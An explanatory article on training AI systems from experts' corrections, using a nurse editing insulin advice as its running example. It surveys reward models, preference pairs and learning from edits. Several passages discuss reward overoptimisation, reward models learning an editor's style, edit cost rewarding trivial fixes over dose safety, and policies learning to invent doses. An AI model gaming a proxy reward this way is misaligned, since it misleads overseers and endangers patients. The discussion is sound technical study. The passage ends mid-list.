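# Learning reward models from expert corrections: reinforcement learning from coach feedback and its pitfalls

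## What is reinforcement learning from coach feedback?

Reinforcement learning from coach feedback trains an AI system on the corrections that a professional makes to its work. The coach is qualified in the field, such as a nurse, a sonographer or a driving instructor. A correction is a changed version of what the system did: an edited text, a redirected movement or a replaced action. Engineers use the corrections to train a second model that scores the system's outputs, and then train the system to earn high scores.

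Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients, and a nurse checks each draft before it goes out. A man with type 1 diabetes writes that his blood sugar is high two hours after lunch. The draft contains friendly advice to inject a dose of rapid-acting insulin, but no warning that the insulin he took for lunch is still working and that a second dose could push his blood sugar dangerously low. The nurse deletes the advice to inject, asks him when and how much he last injected, tells him to allow for the insulin still active, and sends the message.

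The exchange is invented, but real models make the same mistake. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models caregivers' questions about high blood sugar in children. Across the four models accessed through programming interfaces and the two accessed through chat windows, they found advice to dose insulin without a clear warning about insulin still active in the body. Clinicians also routinely correct drafts like this one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, and in the live pilots clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a 16-week trial in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and started from the draft in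 58% of them. Only about a quarter of all the messages kept more than a tenth of the suggested text.

### Policy, reward and penalty

The system being trained is the policy, a rule that maps situations to actions or texts. For a language model, the situation is the patient's message plus the text the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). The policy gives every possible next token a probability, and training shifts those probabilities.

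Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise a number called the reward. In chess, the rules supply the reward, since a win counts for more than a loss. No rule scores replies to a diabetic patient, so engineers train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score each output. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a whole text into one number. As Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, it supplies the rewards that the environment provides in ordinary reinforcement learning. When a nurse corrects a model's draft reply, the edit provides a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same input with one marked as better. Training adjusts the reward model until the nurse's version outscores the draft, using a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons.

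The reward model's score is a proxy reward, because it only approximates what the nurse wants. From a few hundred edits, the model might learn that good replies mention the last injection, and then score any reply higher for mentioning it, even a reply about a sprained ankle. If training optimises the policy hard enough for such a score, the score keeps rising while the replies get worse, which is called overoptimisation. The nurse can check for this directly by scoring the policy's current replies, and this new score is called an expert reward.

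A common brake on this is the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, two statisticians), a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. Training then raises the average, over the policy's own replies, of

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where x is the patient's message, y the reply, r the reward model's score, π the policy, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model includes the insulin warning in one reply out of a hundred and the new policy includes it nearly always. The ratio is then about 100 and its natural logarithm about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the change costs roughly 0.46 points of reward, and it will pay only if the reward model values the warning at more than that. The penalty therefore taxes improvements along with everything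 else. Engineers accept the tax because of what happens without it: language models often drift into nonsensical text that scores well, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### The loop

Casper and colleagues describe the general procedure as repeatedly collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. When a coach gives the feedback, the cycle runs as follows.

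1. Act: the policy drafts replies to the week's messages.
2. Correct: the nurse edits the drafts, and the software stores each message with the draft and her version.
3. Fit the reward model: engineers train it to score her versions above the drafts.
4. Update the policy: the policy writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable, subject to the KL penalty. The nurse takes no part in this step, which is how a few hundred edits can influence many thousands of drafts.
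5. Collect new corrections: the nurse returns to work on what the updated policy writes.

The reward model learned from the old policy's drafts, and the new policy writes different ones, so stopping after step 4 would be cheaper but would leave the scores less reliable. Pan and colleagues describe this as a problem of extrapolation. As the policy changes, its texts grow less like those the reward model was trained on, and the scores become guesses. Engineers have to judge how often to go back to the nurse. If they collect new labels too often, they waste information in the labels they already have, and if they wait too long, the policy produces texts that the reward model can't score reliably. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, cites the language model Llama 2, whose developers collected human preferences in 14 stages.

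### How a correction differs from other feedback

A nurse could teach the same model in other ways, and each gives the learner something different.

| Feedback | What the nurse does | What the learner can infer | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives the draft 4 out of 10 | The draft is mediocre, for unknown reasons | Little writing, but a scale that is hard to apply consistently |
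| Comparison | Picks the better of two drafts | Which of the two is better, though both may be unsafe | Reading two drafts |
| Demonstration | Writes a reply without seeing a draft | One good reply, with no comment on the system's own | Writing the whole reply |
| Correction | Edits the draft | A better reply, and where the draft fell short of it | Reading one draft and writing the changes |

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the last two rows by calling a demonstration absolute and a correction relative, because a correction refers to something the system did. A correction also differs from a comparison because it can add missing content. If the model leaves the warning out of both drafts of the insulin message, the nurse can't add it to the data by comparing them, but she can by editing one.

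A correction doesn't record how serious the error was. Comparisons have the same gap, and Casper and colleagues illustrate its effect with two options. Option A is always worth 1 to an evaluator. Option B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise values it at 0. A wins most comparisons, even though the evaluator values B at 4 on average. Similarly, an edit shows that the nurse changed both the insulin advice and the greeting, but not that only one of these changes is a matter of life and death. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem for revised texts in general, saying they cannot estimate how much a revision improves a response without asking a judge.

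There is a formal argument that corrections are not especially informative at all. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to a goal, and ask how far each piece of feedback narrows down the weights w. If Φ stands for the feature totals of a behaviour, a correction yields one inequality,

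w · (Φ(corrected) − Φ(original)) ≥ 0,

and so does a comparison. A demonstration yields many, because the learner assumes that it beats every alternative from the same starting point. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, then comparisons, then corrections. With unlimited feedback comparisons came first, because they can set any two behaviours side by side, while a correction and its original always share a starting point. The result holds for a teacher who never errs and a learner who already knows which features exist. A clinic has neither, and the pairs on offer for comparison there are whatever the policy happens to write. I.e. the ranking is a reason not to assume that an edit beats a choice, and a weak guide to which of them a nurse should be asked for.

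Corrections are usually thought to take a lot of effort, though measured times don't clearly show this. Casper and colleagues call them "relatively high effort", and CH-Wang and colleagues write that direct editing by experts often imposes a high cognitive load and is hard to scale. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models built on comparisons, took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated 10 to 70 US cents. CH-Wang's annotators, who had to judge long answers against a source document, averaged 419 seconds per comparison, and only 455 when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. Reading probably took most of that time. Clinicians in simulations took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted clinical note, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from recorded consultations. These tasks differ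 too much to show which kind of feedback is faster, and clinicians' time costs more than annotators'. The nurse's edits have the advantage that she must make them anyway before the message can go out, whereas comparing a second draft would be extra work.

A designer can also combine several kinds of feedback. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses both demonstrations and comparisons, because people cannot attend to everything while they teach. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a knife across a kitchen may carefully avoid the stove but forget to keep the knife away from people. The robot infers from the demonstrations which aspects the teacher neglected, then asks the teacher to compare movements that differ in exactly those aspects.

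### What makes a domain high-stakes

Insulin shows why such domains are hard to train in. Errors are dangerous and hard to undo. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices classifies insulin as a high-alert medication, and *Development of a protocol on safe practices for insulin preparation and administration* lists coma and death among the effects of excessive doses. Reinforcement learning ordinarily discovers good behaviour by trying bad behaviour and receiving low rewards. No clinic can train a policy to avoid double doses by letting it give them to patients, so the nurse has to catch the error while it is still a draft.

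Serious errors are also rare. If active insulin matters in one message in several hundred, the nurse may work for weeks before the reward model has more than a handful of examples, and a policy that gets all of them wrong can still have an excellent average score. Larian and colleagues had a small version of this problem in a simulated world where lava was the main hazard. Randomly chosen pairs of routes seldom differed in whether they touched the lava, so many of the comparisons gave no information about it.

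The effect on the patient is also delayed. His blood sugar falls hours later, at home, and the clinic may never hear of it. His health would be the natural reward, but it is mostly unavailable when training needs it, so the nurse's opinion of the draft has to stand in. That opinion is good but not perfect. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions, which would include a missing insulin warning, may be particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that is not there.

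Finally, few people can judge how well a specialized task is done. In *Coaching a Robotic Sonographer*, Raina, Balakuntala and colleagues (2024) give the shortage of trained sonographers as a reason to build a scanning robot, but the same shortage limits who can teach it. Metz and colleagues conclude that when a task requires rare expertise, designers should use experts' time for highly informative feedback and let them give instructions or descriptions. For tasks that most people can judge, they conclude that simplicity and low cost may matter more.

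### Where the idea comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developed under nearly opposite conditions. Casper and colleagues trace its roots to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that a person's goals can be learned from their choices, and credit Christiano and co-authors with popularising the present method in 2017. Developers of language models then adopted it on a large scale, mostly hiring raters to pick the better of two outputs because, as Lambert observes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. An industry formed around this work, in which a small contract might cost about 500,000 dollars and deliver weekly batches of judgements for six weeks. Pairwise choice became so standard that, as Metz and colleagues remark, many people use "RLHF" to mean learning from preferences alone.

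"Coach feedback" describes a different choice of teacher and signal rather than naming an established method. The abbreviation COACH is also confusing because it refers to two separate algorithms. One is Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). The other is Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, which *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) credits to Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar. At least one survey, *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), gives MacGlashan's algorithm the full name of Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's.

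Studies that fit the description tend to implement only parts of the loop. Raina and colleagues define coaching as the active engagement of human experts in a trainee's learning. In their work, a sonographer pushes the robot's probe onto a better path during training. The push changes an existing reward based on image quality, and the corrected movements also alter the policy directly. CH-Wang and colleagues have people mark faulty passages and a language model rewrite them, then train on the resulting pairs without a separate reward model.

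## How does a correction become a reward?

When the nurse sends her version of the insulin message, the software has three texts: the patient's message x, the draft y and the corrected version y′. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and to get one from these texts, engineers have to assume something about why she changed the draft and how good her version is. Four assumptions are common, and the same edit trains the policy differently under each.

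| How engineers read the edit | Formula | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| A target to imitate | maximise log π(y′) | Her version is what the policy should have written |
| A preference pair | P(y′ beats y) = σ(r(y′) − r(y)) | Her version is better than the draft, by an unknown amount |
| Evidence about a hidden goal | P(y′) ∝ exp(κ · r(y′)) | She picked it from all the edits she could have made, and each extra point of value makes an edit exponentially likelier |
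| A signal relative to the usual | A(y) = Q(y) − V | Her reaction measures how much better or worse the draft was than what the policy usually writes |

The table omits x, although every formula depends on it. As before, π is the policy and r is the reward. Only the middle two readings produce a reward model, while in the other two the coach's feedback changes the policy directly. Real systems can combine these readings. For example, a push changes both the reward and the policy in Raina and colleagues' robotic sonographer.

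### A target to imitate

The simplest option is to train the policy to write what the nurse wrote, by minimising

L = −log π(y′ | x).

Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning when the policy is a language model and behaviour cloning when it controls a robot. The formula doesn't include the draft, so the policy gets no information about what was wrong with it. If the nurse fixed the insulin advice but left a clumsy greeting because another patient was waiting, the policy learns the greeting too.

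The same problem arises when robots learn from a teacher's imprecise movements. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) show in *From Action Labels to Sets* that a flexible policy can overfit by concentrating its probability in a sharp peak around each action the teacher gave, even when the best action lies between them.

The first of the two COACH algorithms, Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, also belongs here, although the coach never supplies a target. It suits actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. A driving instructor can see that the car should have turned more, but could rarely say by how many degrees, so the algorithm asks only for the direction. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, set out the basic version, which repeats these steps:

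1. The policy observes the situation s and acts, say by turning the wheel 10 degrees.
2. The instructor does nothing, or presses a key for "more" (h = +1) or "less" (h = −1).
3. A second model, H(s), predicts what the instructor will advise in this situation. After each press it moves towards the actual advice: H becomes H + η(h − H), where η is a learning rate.
4. The policy moves its action in the advised direction by |H| · e, where e is a constant that the engineers fix beforehand.

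Suppose e is 5 degrees, η is 0.3 and H starts at zero. Three presses of "more" in the same situation raise H to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66, so the angle grows by 1.5, then 2.6, then 3.3 degrees, to about 17. If the coach now presses "less", H drops to 0.16 and the angle shrinks by only 0.8 degrees. Alternating advice produces smaller steps than repeated advice in one direction, because a coach who goes back and forth is probably fine-tuning. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* adds a constant to |H| in its version of the method, so that learning never stops altogether. It also proposes a new algorithm that sets the step size by how uncertain the two models are.

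This procedure uses no reward. The policy imitates a target that the algorithm creates, 5 degrees beyond the policy's last action. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues contrast this with DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the situations the learner encounters. DAgger's labels are meant to be the best actions, whereas COACH's are only improvements on the current one.

The difference matters when engineers store corrections and train on them again, as they do with neural networks to get more from each one. Suppose the policy was turning the wheel 10 degrees and the software stored a target of 15. If the policy later learns the right angle, 17 degrees, replaying the old target pulls it back toward 15. Li and colleagues note that this problem often forces users of COACH to discard all but recent feedback.

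Their own remedy is to treat a correction as a set of acceptable actions. In the simplest version, the set contains every action closer to the corrected one than to the original. A correction from 10 to 15 degrees then admits anything above 12.5, including 17, so it remains valid as the policy improves. Training raises the total probability of the set,

L = −log π(a ∈ A | s),

where A is the set, and ordinary imitation is the special case in which A contains a single action. As corrections accumulate, the overlap between their sets shrinks. Li and colleagues prove that in a fixed situation with one connected region of good actions it ends up containing only optimal actions, provided that the policy keeps trying actions in the overlap, the teacher sometimes corrects each bad one and every set includes at least one optimal action. A robot seldom meets exactly the same situation twice, so in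 practice the method depends on the network generalising between similar ones.

### A preference pair

A more cautious engineer assumes only that the nurse's version is better than the draft. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, lists this as one of two uses for a correction, the other being to train the policy on it directly. The pair becomes a reward through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

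P(y′ beats y) = σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the version the nurse preferred,

L = −log σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)).

Suppose the reward model gives the corrected insulin message a score of 1.2 and the draft 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training changes the reward model's parameters to reduce the loss, which here means raising the corrected message's score and lowering the draft's. The strength of the training signal on each score is one minus the probability. It is 0.31 here but would be only 0.05 if the corrected message scored 3 points higher than the draft,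 so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, or correctly by only a small margin.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score of 1.2 doesn't mean a reply is good on its own. The size of the gap also doesn't measure how much better the nurse's version is. In the original statistical setting, many judges compare the same two items, and a 69% win rate fixes the gap at 0.8, but the nurse edits each message only once. With a single pair and no restraint, training would keep widening the gap forever, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. Early stopping, penalties and conflicts with other pairs keep the gaps finite, but none of these depends on how dangerous a double dose is.

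Some robotics researchers object that a pair of actions constrains the policy too little. A policy can give 15 degrees a higher probability than 10, as the correction requires, and still give 40 a high probability. Li and colleagues find this especially problematic when the policy is flexible and actions have many dimensions. A KL penalty would help with text, since it keeps the policy near a model that already writes sensible replies.

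Engineers can also use pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces r(x, y) in the loss with β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where β is the strength of the KL penalty, and trains the policy on that loss. The policy then serves as its own reward model. The two main studies of learning from edited text both do this, so they test whether edits work as preference pairs, but not fitting a reward model and then optimising against it.

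### The edit need only improve on the draft

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) uses coactive learning, in which the system proposes something, the user improves it, and the system learns from the improvement. The user has a private reward R*, whose values the learner never sees. The method assumes only that, for an input x, the user's version y′ has a higher reward on average than the system's proposal y, or R*(x, y′) > R*(x, y). This is more realistic than assuming that every message a nurse sends is a model answer, because people fix some errors in a draft and leave others.

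Of course, a tiny improvement teaches less than a large one. Tucker and colleagues measure this with a number α between 0 and 1, the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

R*(x, y′) − R*(x, y) ≥ α · (R*(x, y*) − R*(x, y)) − ξ,

where y* is the best possible reply and ξ allows for edits that fall short or make things worse. If the draft is worth 4 and the best reply 10, an edit with α = 0.5 and no slack is worth at least 7. They then prove that the average shortfall of the policy's drafts from the best replies is at most

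(1 / αT) · (Σξ + Δ),

where T is the number of drafts and Δ the total error of the model that learns to rank the pairs. The learner doesn't need to know α. If the ranking errors grow more slowly than the number of drafts, their contribution shrinks towards zero, even with half-hearted edits. But α is in the denominator, so a nurse who makes a tenth of the possible improvement leaves the guarantee ten times as loose as one who makes all of it. The slack term doesn't shrink at all if she keeps making mistakes at the same rate.

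In the experiments, a language model already trained for the task served as the expert in place of a human editor, and its preferences defined R*. In one condition, it wrote five new replies, and the software selected the one that beat the draft by the smallest margin. In another, it rewrote only the last few tokens of the draft. The policy improved in both conditions, even when the expert changed just the last five tokens of a summary.

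Tucker and colleagues also compared the fresh replies with ordinary pairs, in which the policy writes both texts and the expert picks one. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries to the untrained model's 67% of the time after coactive training and 56% after ordinary comparisons. On a general assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%. Late in training, more than 35% of the summary pairs and more than 45% of the assistant pairs marked the worse text as the better one, but this noise hardly changed the win rates.

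This is good evidence that a policy can learn faster from a preferred text it didn't write than from a choice between two of its own. It is weaker evidence about edits, because the preferred texts used to get those win rates were whole replies by a better model, which are much closer to demonstrations. Random noise is also less harmful than a nurse's mistakes, which may all be of the same type.

### Evidence about a hidden goal

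The pair leaves out everything the nurse could have done and didn't. She might have rewritten the greeting, but she removed the dosing advice instead. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that many kinds of human feedback are choices from a set of options, often an unstated one, and that people are exponentially likelier to choose options with higher reward:

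P(c | r) = exp(κ · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(κ · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is what the person did, and the sum runs over every c′ they could have done. The number κ describes how reliably they choose well. At zero they choose at random, and as κ grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. The function ψ, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding, translates the person's act into behaviour of the system, because the reward is defined only for the system's behaviour. For an edited message, the translation is the new text. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior belief in each possible reward function by the probability of the person's choice under that function.

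Suppose a learner considers two reward functions equally likely. The first gives 3 points for removing the dosing advice, the second gives 3 points for a warmer greeting, and neither rewards anything else. The nurse can leave the draft alone, fix the greeting or remove the advice, and she removes the advice. With κ = 1, the probability of that choice is 0.91 under the first function and 0.05 under the second, so the learner becomes 95% sure of the first. If it treated the edit as a preference pair, it would be only 66% sure, because the pair leaves out the option of fixing the greeting. With κ = 0.1, for a nurse who edits almost at random, the learner would be only 57% sure even if it considered all three options.

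The additional certainty depends on how accurate the list of options is. If the nurse never noticed the greeting, her leaving it alone means nothing, and the learner has become confident for a bad reason. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes these implicit sets of options and that a wrong one can make the inferred reward worse. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

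Several other kinds of feedback are special cases of the formula. It becomes the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options and κ = 1, and it describes a demonstration when every possible behaviour is an option. If κ is infinite, the probabilities become inequalities, which papers name differently. Jeon and colleagues take a correction to be better than every other correction the person could have made, and an "improvement" to be simply better than the original. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses "corrective" for the weaker inequality. Two papers can therefore both report learning from corrections but extract different amounts of information from the same correction.

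This reading is most common in robotics. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes it in the definition of corrections, distinguishing them from interactive imitation partly because the robot uses them to learn a reward function. Grounding is harder in robotics because someone who pushes a robot arm moves it at one moment, but the reward depends on the whole path. Jeon and colleagues describe a method that spreads the push smoothly over the rest of the path while keeping both ends fixed, and then treats the resulting path as what the person wanted.

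A push can also change more than the person intended, since lowering a cup may shift it sideways as well. The robot in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) treats each push as an observation of an unknown parameter in its objective, and updates only the feature that correlates best with the push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that real-time learning methods tend to interpret each correction separately, comparing it with what the robot was doing just before. It proposes learning from the sequence instead, because one correction may depend on another.

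People also choose which type of feedback to give, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice. If someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, the robot can infer that a correction would not have been enough. Clinicians make a similar choice when they set a draft aside and write their own reply, as they often did in the 16-week trial. Ignoring a draft is surely feedback too, but a system that learns only from edited drafts gets nothing from those messages.

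### Better or worse than usual

The other COACH, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, came out of an experiment on how people praise and scold. MacGlashan and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, one group's dog ran straight through the green, another's took a needlessly long detour and a third's followed the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Workers rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of that round received an average of +9.8 from workers whose dog had run through the green, −18.3 from those whose dog had always taken the detour and −10.8 from those whose dog had followed the best route.

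So the same action earned praise or blame depending on what the dog had done before. People were rating the change. In reinforcement learning the matching quantity is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on, and V is the average of Q over the actions that the policy itself would choose. An action better than the policy's average has a positive advantage. As the policy adopts the action, the average catches up and the advantage falls to zero, much as a trainer stops praising a dog for something it always does.

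Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the advantage with a second model, the critic. COACH puts the human in the critic's place and changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · f · ∇ log π(a | s),

where f is the feedback and ∇ log π the direction of change that makes the action likelier. The real-time version works as follows.

1. The robot acts, 30 times a second.
2. The algorithm takes the direction that would make an earlier action likelier and adds it to a running total, which fades over time. The action is from 0.2 seconds before, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.
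3. The trainer presses a button worth +1, +4 or −1, or does nothing.
4. The algorithm multiplies the total by that number and changes the policy accordingly. A +4 uses a second total that fades very slowly, so it rewards a long series of actions.

One of the paper's authors taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours this way, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to neural networks and trained agents in the video game Minecraft from the screen image in 10 to 15 minutes. Its algorithm stores old feedback and reuses it, weighting each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. The weights don't change the feedback itself, which still reflects what the trainer expected of the older policy.

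Strictly speaking, a button press is not a correction, since the coach never shows what the robot should have done. But fitting a reward model to a coach's button presses can still go wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER, an algorithm that fits such a model. Using TAMER, they taught a robot to stay still near a ball, with many rapid rewards, and to drive forward near a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. It then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still to below that of driving forward.

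A clinic that pooled a nurse's ratings from January and June would risk the same problem, because by June she expects better drafts. Preference pairs should be less affected, because her version of the insulin message will still be better than the draft in June, however good the policy has become.

### Using one edit in three ways

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, the second study of edited text, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) try several of these readings on the same data. They point out that a log of edits supports imitation of y′, a preference for y′ over y, and a third signal, the edit cost c, which is the number of words or word pieces that the user inserted, deleted or replaced. In the experiments they divide c by the length of the draft. A model f can learn to predict the cost of a draft by minimising the squared errors (f(x, y) − c)², and reinforcement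 learning can then train the language model to write drafts with a low predicted cost, subject to a KL penalty.

According to their theory, each signal has a weakness. Imitation leaves some error that more data cannot remove. This remaining error is large if the original model is far from ideal and users seldom edit all the way to the best response. Learning from preference pairs avoids this limit, but the pairs must cover the kinds of text that the trained policy might write. Predicting cost works well when cost is a simple function of the text and the original model already writes good responses fairly often.

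The first method for combining the signals adds the imitation loss to the preference loss and trains one policy on the sum. The second trains three policies, one on each loss and one on both, and chooses between them using live edit costs. For each new request, the software picks the policy with the lowest average edit cost so far, after lowering the averages of policies it has rarely tried.

The experiments had a language model with 8 billion parameters write summaries and emails. A larger model played the user, editing to suit hidden preferences such as "second person narrative". A thorough user applied all of the preferences for a given kind of article, and a partial user only a random few. Training used 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails from one type of user, and testing always used the thorough one. These are the average edit costs over 200 test requests, where lower is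 better:

| Training | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation barely improved summaries when the edits were partial. Training on preference pairs worked best for emails, but when the edits were thorough, it made summaries worse than no training at all. Policies trained on pairs, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed the repetitions from every method's output before measuring. Adding the losses together worked very well for summaries but did almost nothing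 for emails when the user made only partial edits.

Misra and colleagues favour choosing among the policies because its worst result is the least bad. But its score on that measure is 0.159, against 0.161 for the combined loss, a difference well within the variation between runs. The combined loss did better in three of the four columns, and did so again in the same three when a different model played the test user. The safer conclusion is that imitation and preference pairs can each fail badly alone and that it is worth having both.

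The study did not run reinforcement learning against predicted edit cost, citing the difficulty of implementing it in the cautious form that its theory requires. That variant is the closest to fitting a reward model and optimising against it, so this loop remains untested. The experiments use edit cost only to choose between finished policies.

Edit cost would be a risky reward for the nurse's clinic. Changing "take another dose" to "skip another dose" replaces one word, while a new greeting may take ten, so a policy that minimises editing gains more from getting the greeting right than the dose. If the nurse doesn't notice that a draft is dangerous and leaves it unedited, its edit cost is zero.

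### Why edit pairs are not ordinary comparisons

In ordinary RLHF, both texts in a pair usually come from a language model, often the policy itself. In an edit pair, the model writes only the draft, and the user revises it. Tucker and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the user guides the search for better replies instead of leaving it to chance. Misra and colleagues note that this difference affects both the theory and the results. They recover the Bradley-Terry formula for edit pairs only by assuming that the probability of a user editing y into y′, divided by the probability of editing y′ into y, equals the probability of y′ divided by the probability of y under the ideal policy.

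Another risk is that the reward model learns to recognise the nurse's style. This is an inference from how the data arise, and neither study tests it. In every edit pair, the winner is the version she edited, so anything that distinguishes her writing from the model's will predict the winner, whether or not it improves the reply. She may write shorter sentences, use the clinic's abbreviations or make the odd typing error. A reward model could reach a very low loss from these cues alone and never learn about active insulin. During reinforcement learning, it would then give the highest scores to the machine-written replies that read most like hers. Both studies used language models as editors, so their results cannot show whether this happens with human writing, although a reward model might equally learn to tell one language model's style from another's.

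A clinic could test for this problem with little effort. The nurse would pick the better draft in some pairs that the policy wrote without her edits, and the engineers would check whether the reward model scores her choices higher. If the model ranks edited texts above drafts almost perfectly but does little better than chance on these pairs, it has probably learned to detect editing. She could also reword a few drafts without improving them, and a sound reward model should give both versions similar scores.

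When the nurse sends a draft unchanged, y′ equals y and the difference in scores is zero under any reward model, so the pair provides no training signal. Imitation does use these drafts, and their edit cost is zero. If a reward model is trained only on edit pairs, the policy's own writing appears only as the rejected reply, even when it resembles drafts the nurse was happy to send.

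## What do experts' edits teach a model by mistake?

A correction can be right and still teach the policy to make things up. For example, the nurse might phone the man with type 1 diabetes before answering his message and learn that he injected six units at noon. She adds the dose and the time to the reply, but his message mentioned neither, so the policy couldn't have derived them from its input. If engineers train the policy to write what she wrote, it learns that good replies state a recent dose, and because it can't phone the next patient, it has to invent the number.

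*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) calls her addition an ungrounded edit. An edit is grounded if information in the model's input can justify it, and ungrounded if it rests on something else, such as a phone call, an examination or the clinician's private judgement. Ungrounded edits are often true, but a model can't derive them from its input.

Ungrounded edits are also common. Jeong and colleagues studied 30,000 encounters from 2023 to 2026, in more than 50 specialties, in which an ambient scribe (software that turns a recorded consultation into a note) wrote a draft and a clinician edited it. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. The estimate is rough, because it multiplies the 57% of notes that a language model flagged by the 80% that one researcher judged to be true positives in a hand review of 20 encounters. With a sample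 that small, the true-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which would put the share of notes between a third and a half, too many to ignore even at the low end. The calculation also leaves out any ungrounded edits the language model missed.

### Sorting the edits

Jeong and colleagues split each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes that have a single reason behind them, and then classify each edit along three axes.

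| Axis | Question | Examples from the nurse's work |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | Does the edit change medical content? | Deleting the advice to inject; turning a paragraph into a list |
| Grounded or ungrounded | Can the model's input justify it? | Adding a warning because the patient wrote that he ate two hours ago; adding the dose he gave by phone |
| Global or personal | Would most clinicians make it? | Correcting the name of a drug; preferring "y.o." to "year old" |

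The middle question applies only to clinical edits, which come in five types: correcting a factual error, adding missing information, cutting inessential detail, replacing vague terms with specific ones, and changing how certain a statement sounds. Personal edits are usually stylistic, but not always, since some clinicians hedge more than others.

### Training on the edits, with and without a filter

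Real clinicians' edits are not public, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. The task was to write the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. They started with 5,821 admissions and took the following steps.

1. Three small language models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) each drafted a summary from the notes that preceded discharge.
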